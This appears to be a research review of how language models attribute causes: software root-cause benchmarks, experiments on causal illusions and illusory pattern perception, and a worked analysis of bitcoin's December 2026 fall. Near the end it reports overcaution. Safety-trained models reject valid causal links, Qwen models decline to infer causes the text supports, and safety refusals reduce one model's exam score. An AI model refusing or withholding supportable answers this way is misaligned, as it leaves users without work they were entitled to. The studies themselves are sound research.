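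Gopal and Krishnan also tested a rule that their agent should prefer the candidate whose anomalies began first. When they deleted the rule from its instructions, the agent solved 19 of 78 failures instead of 11, and its typical error in dating the start of a fault fell from 700 seconds to 34. They suspect that the rule misled the agent because the testers often injected faults less than half an hour apart, so many time windows began with leftover effects of the previous fault. This was a single run without a significance test, but it illustrates the post hoc mistake, because something abnormal nearly always came first and often had nothing to do with the failure.

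### Stories about real data

The most common mistake in Kim and colleagues' table is a form of confabulation, in which the agent retrieved real measurements and gave them a coherent meaning they didn't have. Checking the facts would not catch this mistake, as with Bloomberg's headlines about Saddam Hussein.

Kim and colleagues warned Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of their five models, about the common mistakes and gave it 70 of the bank's failures. The model acknowledged the warnings in its written reasoning but still misread the data in the same ways. A second prompt, which required a hypothesis for every type of measurement, broadened the model's search but did not improve its interpretation.

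All five models misread data at similar rates when run inside the same agent. Kim and colleagues blame the agent's design, but the similar rates don't establish that, because language models may share the weakness. A design change did reduce a different problem, communication errors between the half of the agent that planned the investigation and the half that wrote the code. The two halves had exchanged only short summaries, and when the researchers gave each the other's full work, these errors fell by up to 15 percentage points.

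Models have even less evidence when they see only a written incident report. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) found that they often made up plausible causes. In one case, a model correctly identified that file uploads had failed but blamed a generic "backend service, API, or database" problem. The real cause was a changed setting in the load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. Automatic scoring still gave the answer high marks because it measured how many words the answer shared with the true explanation.

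### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Even with exact marking, an answer with a bad explanation can score well. Xu and colleagues describe an agent that investigated a failure at the bank on 6 March 2021. It correctly identified Tomcat01 as the faulty server, but concluded that the server was losing network packets and might have a memory leak, when the recorded reason was network latency (delay). The answer got full marks because the question asked only for the component. The bank's list has only 14 components, so a blind guess would be right about 7 percent of the time.

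Fang and colleagues found that their models named at least one faulty service in 76.0 percent of cases, but in only 61.5 percent did the models also connect it to the symptom by a path the researchers had verified. Nearly one in five of the correct answers therefore lacked a sound explanation. Lyu found that in 33.1 percent of the shop's cases and 29.4 percent of the ticket service's, OpenAI's GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all the evidence needed to confirm it.

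Not all of these answers were lucky. An experienced engineer may recognise a familiar fault and skip some checks. But Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) found in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* that some reasoning mistakes predict whether the final answer is correct, so weak reasoning is at least a warning sign. Sound reasoning matters more outside software. If nobody will ever learn why a share price fell, readers can judge an explanation only by the evidence for it.

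### The shipping service on 21 March 2022

One failure in OpenRCA's online market happened between 9:30 and 10:00 on 21 March 2022. Gopal and Krishnan gave it to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, along with a list of every measurement that had crossed its usual threshold.

The agent found two main suspects, the checkout service and the shipping service. It correctly dated the shipping service's trouble to about 9:54 and noted "very large fs reads", meaning that the service was reading a lot of data from disk. It then dismissed the shipping service in one line, "later onset → likely downstream amplification", and blamed an overloaded processor in the checkout service.

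The list included a single reading in which the shipping service had read 2,410 megabytes from disk, against about 16 for the checkout service. Those figures would have settled the matter, but the agent never compared them because it had written down the smaller one and only described the larger one in words.

The researchers tested the agent on the same failure again, this time with a set of written rules. One rule was that sustained disk reads above 100 megabytes per measurement point to a disk fault. The agent recorded 2,410, 5,642 and 3,702 megabytes in consecutive measurements from one copy of the shipping service, while the checkout service had only brief bursts of 4 to 31 megabytes. The agent identified heavy disk reads on the shipping service as the cause and gave the correct start time. Its answer matched the recorded cause, and its score rose from 0 to 1.

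The second run isn't a fair test of the agent, because the people who wrote the rules had studied labelled failures from the same system. Gopal and Krishnan ran a better test, using rules that a model had extracted from 70 failures in one copy of the market. On a second copy, those rules raised the number of solved failures from 11 to 28 out of 78, a gain too large to explain by chance.

As in the first run, the evidence was usually available. In 69 of the 70 failures in the first copy, the faulty component had at least one abnormal measurement. In 36 of 37 cases where the agent named the wrong component, a second agent that knew the right one found usable evidence for it. But hindsight makes such evidence easier to find, and Gopal and Krishnan accept that their method probably understates how often the data were ambiguous.

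### When the evidence fits two causes

Every question in OpenRCA has an answer, partly because three engineers reviewed 412 failure records and dropped 77 in which the telemetry was missing, revealed no cause, or contradicted the recorded cause. This made the marking fairer, but it also removed the cases in which the best answer was "the evidence doesn't show the cause". An agent that gives that answer to one of the remaining questions scores zero, the same as for a wrong guess, so it can only gain by guessing.

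*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) includes cases where a guess is always wrong. Its failures occur in chains of AI agents rather than on servers. For example, one step picks the wrong record and a later step updates it. Zhu and Pu planted the same error at two different steps, then hid the details that distinguished the two cases, so a model saw identical data for both. The correct answer was "insufficient evidence", which the instructions allowed. The table also shows the results when the instructions told models to rule out other possible origins first.

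| Model | Named one origin when two fitted equally | Same, told to rule out rivals | Abstained when the evidence was sufficient | Same, told to rule out rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

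Telling the models to rule out rival explanations helped three of them, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol withhold more answers that the evidence supported. With that instruction, Claude Opus 5 made almost no errors of either kind.

The same models never named a single origin when Zhu and Pu hid most of the data. They made mistakes when they had plenty of detail that did not distinguish the two causes. A well-covered market move is much more like the second situation. In another part of the study, the records showed that a task had failed but not which decision had caused it. About 98 percent of the models' answers then attributed the failure to the later step where the damage appeared.

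Some working systems are designed to abstain. *The Abstention Protocol* (2026) describes CoreSec, which diagnoses faults in data-centre networks. About 60 percent of its abstentions come from missing or outdated telemetry and 39 percent from conflicting signals. When it abstains, it blocks automatic repairs, which could make things worse, and sends engineers a summary of the missing data and the components that looked suspicious. An assistant asked about a share price could similarly list what it had checked and what it couldn't find out.

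Missing data can also be mistaken for evidence that nothing is wrong. *Diviner* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in large computer systems, points out that a search that times out does not show that a symptom is absent. Likewise, an assistant whose news search fails should not report that there was no news.

In all these cases something had gone wrong. *Causely* (2026), a software vendor's study of its own product, includes a test on a healthy system, in which an agent reported a nonexistent incident. The agent stopped doing this once it had access to the vendor's product, which showed no active root cause. Such tests are rare in root-cause analysis, though researchers have run them on other kinds of data.

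### What markets and polls lack

An agent diagnosing a failure in OpenRCA's online market chooses from 56 components and 15 reasons, and one of the 840 combinations is right. There is no such list of possible causes for a change in a share price. Software also has a map of which services call which, so an engineer can rule out a component that had no connection to the failure. News is harder to rule out as the cause of a share price change, because almost any news could have some connection to a large company.

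Software metrics and share prices differ less in timing than they seem to, since OpenRCA's metrics arrive about once a minute and share prices change faster than that. But a server's log records when a fault appeared, while a news article may come out hours after traders learned of the event. Changes in polls are harder still to date, because each poll covers several days.

The biggest difference is that engineers can undo a change. If errors stop when they restore the old version of a program and return with the new one, they have strong evidence of the cause, as did the company that showed its old sign-up form to half of its visitors. Nobody can rerun 23 November 2026 to see how Nvidia's shares would have moved if the board had not reinstated Jensen Huang. OpenRCA doesn't test whether agents can check a cause by undoing a change, because they work from recordings.

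Engineers also accumulate solved cases, which allowed Gopal and Krishnan's rules to help on a second system. Investors have many past explanations but few confirmed ones, so rules drawn from those explanations could repeat old mistakes.

For these reasons, a benchmark score is a poor guide to how often an assistant will be right about markets. Suppose a model finds the cause of 80 percent of software failures and, though this is unlikely, does as well with share prices whenever a cause can be found. If only half of the moves people ask about have an identifiable cause, and the model names one every time, it will be right for 40 percent of those moves. The kinds of mistakes a model makes on the benchmark are probably a better guide than its score, since an agent in any field can dismiss a rival explanation without comparing the figures.

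## Experiments that give models data with no causal link

In nearly all of the software tests, something had broken and the model had to work out what. Researchers have also given models data in which the supposed cause has no effect, so a model that blames it is wrong.

One early test, *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2024), used 100 absurd correlations from a website, including one between UFO sightings in Utah and the number of US patents. The researchers gave three models a research summary of each correlation and asked for a newspaper headline. About 35 percent of the headlines from OpenAI's GPT-4o-Mini and 34 percent of those from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro implied a cause, compared with 22 percent in an earlier study of press releases written by people. All three models wrote more causal headlines when the user wrongly described the finding as causal.

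The comparison with people is rough, because the press releases described real research and the prompt asked the models for something "catchy". Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) got similar results for GPT-4o-Mini in a larger test with 1,000 correlations, reported in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet implied a cause in 17.5 percent of headlines, fewer than people did.

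Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave models statements about which variables were correlated and asked which caused which. Such statements can sometimes support a conclusion. For example, if rain and a sprinkler are each correlated with a wet lawn but not with each other, the wet lawn does not cause them. The models did little better than chance, according to Carro and colleagues. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, do better on this test.

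### A medicine that makes no difference

Psychologists study the same mistake in people using null-contingency data, in which the outcome is equally frequent with and without the supposed cause.

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 (A) | 60 (B) |
| Did not take the pill | 40 (C) | 60 (D) |

Barreiro, Del Carpio and colleagues (2025), in *Presentation format influences the strength of causal illusions*, give the usual measure of contingency, which is the difference between the two recovery rates:

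ΔP = A / (A + B) − C / (C + D) = 40/100 − 40/100 = 0

If 60 of the people who took the pill had recovered, ΔP would be 0.2. The same calculation works for share prices. If a share falls on 40 percent of the days with a new analyst report and on 40 percent of the days without one, a new report is no reason to expect a fall.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 medical scenarios with null contingency for a later paper with the same main title, *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* In some, the model played a doctor treating a rare disorder called Drizzlemorn with an experimental medicine called Glimber. It received records showing which of 20 to 100 patients took the medicine and which recovered. Other scenarios used unnamed illnesses, alternative treatments such as acupuncture, or familiar drugs such as paracetamol.

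The model then had to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 ("non-effective") through 50 ("quite effective") to 100 ("totally effective"), replying with only a number. Carro and colleagues ran each scenario ten times and counted 0 as the correct answer.

| Model | Mean rating | Median rating | Answers of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 75 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 50 | 4.6% |
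| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 50 | 20.5% |

The paper reports identical averages for a second run with the models' randomness turned down, which is probably a copying error. A third run, at the default settings, gave similar figures. Ratings were no lower for invented medicines than for real ones, so the models weren't simply relying on what they knew about paracetamol.

### What a rating of 50 means

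The paper prints one scenario in full. Of 32 patients, 26 took the medicine and 13 of them recovered, while 3 of the 6 who didn't take it also recovered. (The paper's own summary of this example wrongly gives a recovery rate of 80 percent in both groups, but the contingency is zero either way.)

Half of the patients who took the medicine recovered, so a model that interpreted "how effective" as "how often do people who take this get better" would answer 50, which is the median rating for two of the three models. But 50 is also the middle of the scale, which a model might default to when uncertain, and it was labelled "quite effective". The results don't show which explanation is right. A better test would vary the recovery rate while keeping it equal in the two groups. If the ratings fell to 20 when the rate fell to 20 percent, the models would be reporting the recovery rate. GPT-4o-Mini's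 average of 75.7 is harder to explain as a recovery rate, at least if the other scenarios resemble the printed one.

The only correct answer is also at the bottom of the scale, so every error raises the average. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme values. Human studies have the same problem. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* (2024) compared a scale that started at zero with one that also allowed negative ratings for causes that prevent the outcome. People rated the causal link as stronger on the first scale, but still reported one on the second.

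The scale also gives a model no way to express uncertainty, and six untreated patients are not much evidence. The standard error of the difference between the two recovery rates in the printed example is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 26 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 6) = 0.23, or 23 percentage points

The medicine could therefore help or harm a good deal without these records showing it. Suppose a careful doctor with no earlier opinion of the medicine reported its average possible benefit, counting any harm as zero. If the possible effects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 23, that average would be about 0.4 × 23, or 9. So a small positive rating is defensible, but not one of 33 or 75. Lee, Chow and colleagues criticise the standard procedure on related grounds, for assuming that people start without beliefs about the supposed cause and that a single number captures what they have learned.

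### How people do on the same kind of data

Carro and colleagues tested no people, and they warn that earlier human studies differ too much from theirs for a fair comparison. The study by Barreiro and colleagues is close enough for a rough one. They asked people whether a substance cured headaches, using a nearly identical scale. In their data, 18 of the 24 patients who took the substance recovered, as did 6 of the 8 who did not take it, which is 75 percent of each group.

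People who saw the patients one at a time gave an average rating of 59. Those who saw a table of numbers averaged 54. Those who saw a tree diagram, which splits the patients into takers and non-takers before showing how many recovered, averaged 40. GPT-4o-Mini's ratings were higher than all three averages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were about the same as the tree-diagram group's, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's were lower.

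Carro and colleagues take their results as support for the view that language models repeat causal language without understanding causes. But many people make the same mistake, and we don't usually conclude that they have no understanding of causes.

In their second experiment, Barreiro and colleagues asked people how they had reached their ratings. About a third of those whose method was clear had looked only at patients who took the substance. Their ratings averaged 72, close to the 75 percent of those patients who recovered. People who compared the two recovery rates gave an average rating of 24. Some of this second group noticed that the rates were equal but still gave a high rating, sometimes because they thought the question asked for the recovery rate.

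An assistant that searches for news on the day of a price fall does what the first group did. It finds an event and a fall together, but doesn't count the days when a similar event occurred and the price held steady. Counting those days can reveal a null contingency, but it helps little when the event is as rare as the return of Nvidia's chief executive.

The test by Carro and colleagues also didn't let models show their working. An assistant that can run code could count the patients in each group and calculate ΔP exactly. All three models date from 2024. Every scenario had the same correct answer, so a model that always replied "0" would have scored perfectly, even though it would also dismiss medicines that work.

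### Suspicious emails and a bed and breakfast

Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) avoided several of these problems in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*. Illusory pattern perception is the tendency to see a meaningful relationship in evidence that is random, unrelated or too weak to support one. The researchers compared nine models with people on three tasks, using about 100 answers from each model and about 100 people per task.

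One task used two short stories. In the first, you are up for promotion. The day before you meet your superiors, you notice a sudden jump in emails between your boss and the coworker who sits next to you, and then you don't get the promotion. In the second, you own shares in one of three local construction companies. The families of all three owners check into the same bed and breakfast, all three companies raise their prices sharply, and your shares make you a lot of money. After each story, participants rated how much the two events might be connected, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("a great deal"), with 4 labelled "uncertain".

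People averaged 4.34, and the nine models averaged 5.37. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, averaged 6.24, between "very likely" and "a great deal". A small DeepSeek model averaged 4.14, which was not significantly above 4.

Mai and colleagues treat 4 as the rating that the evidence supports. That is debatable, because the stories hint at a causal link. Any competition regulator would be interested in competitors who gather in one place and then all raise their prices. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the jump in emails in the first story is five times as likely if the coworker influenced the decision as if not. Someone who initially thought such influence was 10 percent likely should now put it at 36 percent, and someone who started at 30 percent should put it at 68 percent. Both starting points are reasonable, so a rating a little above or below 4 is too. But to reach 90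 percent, a reader would have to start at 64 percent, before seeing any emails.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) faces the same difficulty with another set of causal puzzles, which have no single correct probability because they don't specify how strong the causes are. It instead tests whether a model's answers fit one consistent set of causal assumptions. Letting models reason step by step improved the fit. But consistency is a weaker standard than accuracy, since a model could be consistently too suspicious.

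### What happened when the evidence changed

Mai and colleagues also rewrote the stories, which gives better evidence of overstatement than the distance from 4. In one version the timing counted against a connection, because the promotion decision came before the emails and the pricing decisions came before the visits. In another, records showed that the coworker had influenced the promotion committee and that the owners had agreed on the price rises during their stay. The last column of the table, calculated from the other three, shows how far the ambiguous story's rating was from the contrary-evidence rating towards the direct-evidence rating, as a share of the gap between them.

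| Model | Contrary evidence | Ambiguous evidence | Direct evidence | Share of the gap covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 6.24 | 6.98 | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 2.60 | 5.89 | 6.71 | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.62 | 5.94 | 6.61 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.67 | 4.58 | 6.70 | 47% |

All four models adjusted their ratings to the evidence instead of rating everything highly. They also used the order of events when the story stated it, which models did less reliably in the timestamp tests. But GPT-5.2 rated an unexplained burst of emails almost as highly as a record of actual interference. An assistant with the same tendency would sound nearly as sure about the cause of a price move that merely followed some news as about one with a documented cause. Mai and colleagues didn't give the rewritten stories to people, so we don't know how people's ratings would compare.

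They also wrote eight more ambiguous stories, and GPT-5.2's ratings averaged 6.17 across all ten, so the high ratings were not limited to the first two. In one new story, a rival restaurant's manager speaks to the health inspector shortly before your restaurant fails its inspection. Nearly all the new stories have this plot, in which someone contacts a decision-maker just before a decision goes against you. Many readers would suspect foul play, so the extra stories don't show whether 4 is the right answer.

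The researchers classified the explanations from three smaller models and found that between 24 and 33 percent relied on how close together in time the events occurred. Most of the stories make this kind of post hoc explanation tempting.

### Two companies with equal records

Another task tested whether models mistake more evidence for better evidence. Participants read 36 statements about two companies and chose one to invest in. The larger company had 16 positive and 8 negative statements, and the smaller had 8 positive and 4 negative, so two-thirds of each company's statements were positive. Mai and colleagues expected an unbiased participant to choose each company half the time.

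GPT-5.2 chose the smaller company 43 percent of the time, which was not significantly below half. People chose it 40 percent of the time, GPT-4o 21 percent and GPT-5 9 percent. When both companies had the same number of statements, GPT-5.2 still chose the originally smaller one 43 percent of the time, so the number of statements seems to have made no difference to it. GPT-4o's figure rose from 21 to 43 percent.

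GPT-5.2 did much worse on a task about woodland animals that had the same design as the investment task. Asked to pick a teammate from one of two groups with equally good records, it chose the group with fewer statements 12 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for people. One good result on the investment task is therefore weak evidence that a model handles evidence well in general.

Choosing the larger company is also not clearly a mistake. A standard formula for estimating a rate from a few observations adds one to both the positive and negative counts, which gives 17/26, or 65.4 percent, for the larger company and 9/14, or 64.3 percent, for the smaller. An investor who followed it would choose the larger company every time. This defence does not apply to a further version of the task, in which the larger company had 14 positive and 8 negative statements, a slightly worse record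 with or without the formula. GPT-4o still chose the smaller company only 35 percent of the time, and GPT-5.2 only 41 percent.

When two companies are equally good, the best answer may be that the statements give no reason to prefer either. But the instructions required participants to answer, and Mai and colleagues excluded replies that made no clear choice. A model that refused to invent a preference would have been left out of the results instead of getting credit.

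The exclusions hardly affected the figures. GPT-5.2 had no answers excluded on any task, and GPT-5 had 6 of 100 excluded on the investment task, too few to explain its strong preference for the larger company. The instruction to choose matters more, because it probably discouraged refusals. The ratings for the stories don't have this problem, since a participant could always answer "uncertain".

### Ways to lower the ratings

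Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompts helped somewhat. It lowered the models' average rating for the ambiguous stories from 5.37 to about 4.8, or from 24 percent above the human average to 11 percent above it.

A longer reminder told the model to outline other explanations, weigh the evidence on both sides and acknowledge uncertainty. Mai and colleagues tested it on three small open models, whose internal workings they could also examine. The next table shows the average ratings for the two original stories. The last column gives the results when they changed the models' internal activity and used no reminder.

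| Model | Original prompt | With the reminder | With changed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 5.94 | 4.90 | 4.48 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.12 | 3.80 | 4.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 4.14 | 3.44 | 3.80 |

The DeepSeek model's original rating was already close to "uncertain", and the reminder pushed it well below that, to 3.44. If the evidence supports a rating of 4, as Mai and colleagues assume, then 3.44 is an error in the other direction. They tested only for ratings above 4, so they didn't count it as an error.

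To change the activations, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. They recorded which features became more or less active when the prompt contained the reminder. Features linked to analysis, such as weighing evidence, became more active, while those linked to details of the story became less active. Then, while the model wrote its answer, the researchers directly made similar changes to the ten features that had changed the most.

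Part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the model. Changing ten randomly chosen features in the Llama model lowered its rating from 5.94 to 5.31, slightly less than half the drop from changing the selected features. Pushing the activations in a random direction had almost no effect. Stronger changes to the selected features lowered the rating to 4.06 but made 32 of 100 answers unusable.

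Mai and colleagues don't report trying the reminder or the changed activations on the stories with direct evidence. A method that also lowered the ratings for those stories would make a model more doubtful in general, even about causes it had good reason to name. Developers can also try to change the tendency through training.

### Newer models and excessive doubt

Neither study included a model from the second half of 2026. Leban and colleagues report the closest results for such models. Their fictional scenarios include hidden factors, such as a soil property that affects both whether farmers irrigate and how much soil their fields lose. Such a scenario is harder than a null-contingency task because irrigation and erosion are correlated.

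The more realistic exam had about 34 questions with a definite right answer, some about abstaining and some about other causal judgements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 96 percent right, GLM-5.3 got 73 percent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 69 percent and Kimi K3 got 67 percent. Refusals by the provider's safety systems affected Fable's score. The older GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each got 81 percent, so newer models are not always better at this. The models could run code, which Carro and colleagues did not allow, so the scores don't show how they would answer if they had to reply with a single number.

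*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how models find causes in text, reports that many models infer causes where there are none. This may be because writers often use phrases like "led to" but rarely mention that two events were unconnected. But models in Alibaba's Qwen series often declined to infer a cause, citing a lack of information, even when the text contained enough.

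*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) calls a similar failure the "Skepticism Trap". Models with safety training often rejected valid causal links, which made them look accurate on cases where no link existed. The results suggest that much of the problem comes from how models choose their final answer rather than from missing knowledge about causes. The paper's remedy is to check whether a model's reasoning supports its answer. With that check, models moved towards accepting more real causal links while still rejecting false ones.

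## Bitcoin's fall in December 2026: one question answered in full

Bitcoin lost nearly a third of its value between Thursday 3 December and Saturday 5 December 2026. The day before the fall, US security agencies had disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Bitcoin's owners authorise payments with digital signatures, and anyone who could break the cryptography behind those signatures could steal their coins.

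The obvious explanation, that this news frightened people into selling, is probably right. But neither the agencies nor the companies said whether the weaknesses affected bitcoin, the price had already been falling for a month, and some of the sellers were forced to sell. Bitcoin's fall is therefore harder to explain than Nvidia's jump.

### The price and the news, in order

Several reports give a rough timeline. *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (Berkowitz, 2026), published by Axios, charts the week's prices. BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, covers Thursday morning, and EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Slides to $50,697 as $24.76 Million in Long Positions Are Liquidated* (2026) covers early Friday. Two reports from less established sites fill gaps. They are VPNLab.io's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000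 on AI cryptography fears* (2026) and Crypto With Block's *Bitcoin Falls Below $42,000* (2026), which relays figures from the news site CoinDesk. Monday's price comes from ABC News' *Why is bitcoin plunging?* (2026).

| New York time | News | Bitcoin's price |
|---|---|---|
| Sat 28 Nov, 8 a.m. | | $59,166 |
| Mon 30 Nov | Anthropic announces a theoretical attack on newer, quantum-resistant encryption | |
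| Tue 1 Dec | | $61,243, the week's peak |
| Wed 2 Dec | US agencies warn about current cryptography | |
| Night of 2–3 Dec | Cloudflare's chief executive calls the findings a "big deal" | near $59,500 |
| Thu 3 Dec, 3 a.m. | | about $56,100 |
| Thu, before 10:20 a.m. | | about $51,000, then $52,838 |
| Fri 4 Dec, 3 a.m. | | $50,697 |
| Fri, 8:30 a.m. | | about $52,000 |
| Fri, by 4:34 p.m. | A rumour about OpenAI is circulating | |
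| Fri, from 5:30 p.m. | | $47,500 to below $42,000 in half an hour |
| Sat 5 Dec, 8:30 a.m. | | $41,600, after a low of $40,810 |
| Sat, around midday | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement | $43,300 to $44,700, then back down |
| Mon 7 Dec, 5 p.m. | | $47,600 |

The prices marked "about" come from working backwards from a reported percentage change.

Monday's announcement didn't lower bitcoin's price, which reached its peak for the week a day later. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that independent cryptographers had said the attack was impractical and today's encryption was unaffected, so bitcoin's owners had little reason to sell.

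On Wednesday the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two messages.

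Bitcoin trades around the clock, so people could have sold at once, yet the price had hardly moved by that night. The steep fall came several hours later. In the meantime, Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, had posted about the findings on X. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* that Prince also suggested, in a post he later deleted, that the findings were worse than breaking RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard. The timing of the fall fits Prince's posts at least as well as it fits the warning. To separate their effects, we would need the time of each post to the minute and a record of the night's trades.

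The two companies confirmed in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on Saturday, that they had found the weaknesses and that the government's warning referred to them. They said the public faced no immediate threat, but did not name an algorithm. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048. That should have reassured banks more than bitcoin's owners, because bitcoin's signatures rely on elliptic curves, a different kind of mathematics.

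### Which fall?

Bitcoin's price swings widely even in quiet weeks, so we should check whether the fall needs explaining. Bitcoin's annualised volatility has ordinarily been about 50 percent in recent years, which is equivalent to a daily volatility of 2.6 percent, since bitcoin trades 365 days a year. Thursday's fall of 10.6 percent was four times that, and the fall of about 20 percent in the 24 hours to Saturday morning was nearly eight times.

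01 Capital's *Bitcoin’s $41,000 Break Tests Market Liquidity as Quantum Migration Moves to Operations* (2026) reports that a gauge of the volatility traders expect reached a record 146.56 percent during the sell-off. That implies a daily spread of only 7.7 percent, so a 20 percent fall was large even for a panic.

The explanation also depends on the start date. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) put Saturday's price at about half its level on 4 November, which must have been around $82,000. Bitcoin had therefore lost 28 percent by 28 November, four days before the agencies' warning, and then lost another 31 percent. The warning can't explain the first fall. Rumours about AI and encryption had begun by late November and may explain a little of it. Cabral's *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow* (2026) dates the decline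 from a $6.3 billion breach at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October.

Some journalists treated the two falls as one. Tangermann (2026), in *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography*, named one cause in the headline, then noted that bitcoin was "already looking soggy" and gave its loss since early September. Sabin likewise reported a fall of more than 40 percent since 4 September alongside a panic that was about a week old.

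An assistant should also check reported falls against reported prices. ABC News reported that bitcoin fell 25 percent over five days, to about $47,600. A fall of that size would have had to start above $63,000, which is higher than the week's peak.

### The rival causes

The main rival explanation from ordinary market news is that investors expected interest rates to rise. AFP and a Deutsche Bank memo quoted by ABC News both mentioned higher rates, which make risky investments less attractive. But the S&P 500 was down only 0.6 percent early on Thursday, and London's FTSE 100 was near a record high. Even if bitcoin usually moved three times as far as the S&P 500, the wider market would account for less than 2 percentage points of Thursday's 10.6 percent fall, and the rest would be an abnormal return. One analyst told AFP that the cryptocurrency sell-off had put pressure on other risky investments,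 so shares may have fallen partly because bitcoin did.

Forced selling is a different kind of cause because falling prices trigger it. Suppose a trader puts up $10,000, borrows $40,000 and buys $50,000 of bitcoin. A 20 percent fall would wipe out the trader's own money, so the exchange sells the bitcoin before the price gets that low. The sale pushes the price down further, which triggers more forced sales. Berkowitz reported that more than 500,000 traders had lost positions this way by early Saturday.

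CoinDesk's figures seem to make forced selling the main cause, but they don't separate forced sales from voluntary ones. Between Thursday morning and Friday night, net selling came to about $8.3 billion in bitcoin futures but only $349 million in bitcoin itself. *Was Bitcoin's Crash Driven More by Leverage Than Direct Selling?* (Daodu, 2026) cites figures from the trading firm DWF of $10.2 billion and $113 million. Futures selling was 24 times direct selling in the first pair of figures and 90 times in the second, so the measurements are rough or cover different hours. Both futures totals would also include sales by anyone who read the NSA's warning and used futures to bet on a fall.

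Forced selling also needs something to start it, so it could explain why bitcoin fell 30 percent instead of 10, but not why it fell the first 10 percent.

The half-hour plunge on Friday may have had its own cause. Shaw (2026), in *P=bqp*, reported at 4:34 p.m. that Martin Shkreli, a former drug-company executive, claimed OpenAI had told US officials of a proof that P = BQP. This would mean that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can. A large quantum computer could in principle forge bitcoin's signatures, so if the claim were true, an ordinary computer could too. OpenAI later denied it. The rumour was public at least an hour before the plunge, so it could have been the cause, although an hour is a long delay for this market.

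### Predictions that could separate them

The obvious test is whether other assets with the same cryptography also fell. Ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, also uses elliptic-curve signatures. VPNLab.io reported that ether fell about as much as bitcoin in the 24 hours to Saturday morning, while ABC News reported that it lost only 8 percent in the week to Monday. If ether rebounded over the weekend as much as bitcoin did, both reports can be right only if ether had barely fallen by Friday morning, when bitcoin was already down 13 percent.

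This test is also weaker than it looks, because fear about encryption could explain either result. If ether fell as far as bitcoin, the reason could be that both have the same weakness. If it fell less, investors may expect ether to fix the weakness sooner. Inquisitr reported that the bank Standard Chartered had halved its 2027 forecast for bitcoin, warning that the network's decentralised governance could slow an encryption upgrade. Rival causes, such as traders' borrowing, might also explain an equal fall, because traders borrow to buy ether too.

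Share prices give a better test. Caputo and colleagues reported that cybersecurity shares soared as cryptocurrencies plunged. If investors had simply become wary of risk, most kinds of technology shares should have fallen. We would expect cybersecurity shares to rise if investors feared for encryption, because companies would have to buy more protection, but not if the cause was interest rates or forced selling of bitcoin.

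Price moves in quantum-computing shares may help distinguish the effect of the rumour from that of the earlier warning. *OpenAI量子破解谣言来袭 比特币暴跌量子计算股重挫* (2026), a short report on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, puts their gain that week at about 40 percent, on the theory that quantum computers might one day break bitcoin. On Friday, as the rumour spread, shares in three of the companies each fell more than 10 percent. A general scare about encryption should have helped these companies, but a rumour that ordinary computers could do the same job should have hurt them. But shares that have just risen 40 percent often drop back without any news.

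| Candidate cause | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fear about encryption | Bitcoin falls after the news and cybersecurity shares rise | Both, though bitcoin fell hours after the warning |
| Expected interest-rate rises | Shares fall noticeably too | The S&P 500 fell slightly and the FTSE 100 stayed near its record |
| Forced selling with no news behind it | A sudden plunge and a partial recovery, with cybersecurity shares unaffected | A plunge and a partial recovery, but cybersecurity shares soared |
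| The OpenAI rumour (Friday only) | Bitcoin and quantum-computing shares fall together | Both fell on Friday |

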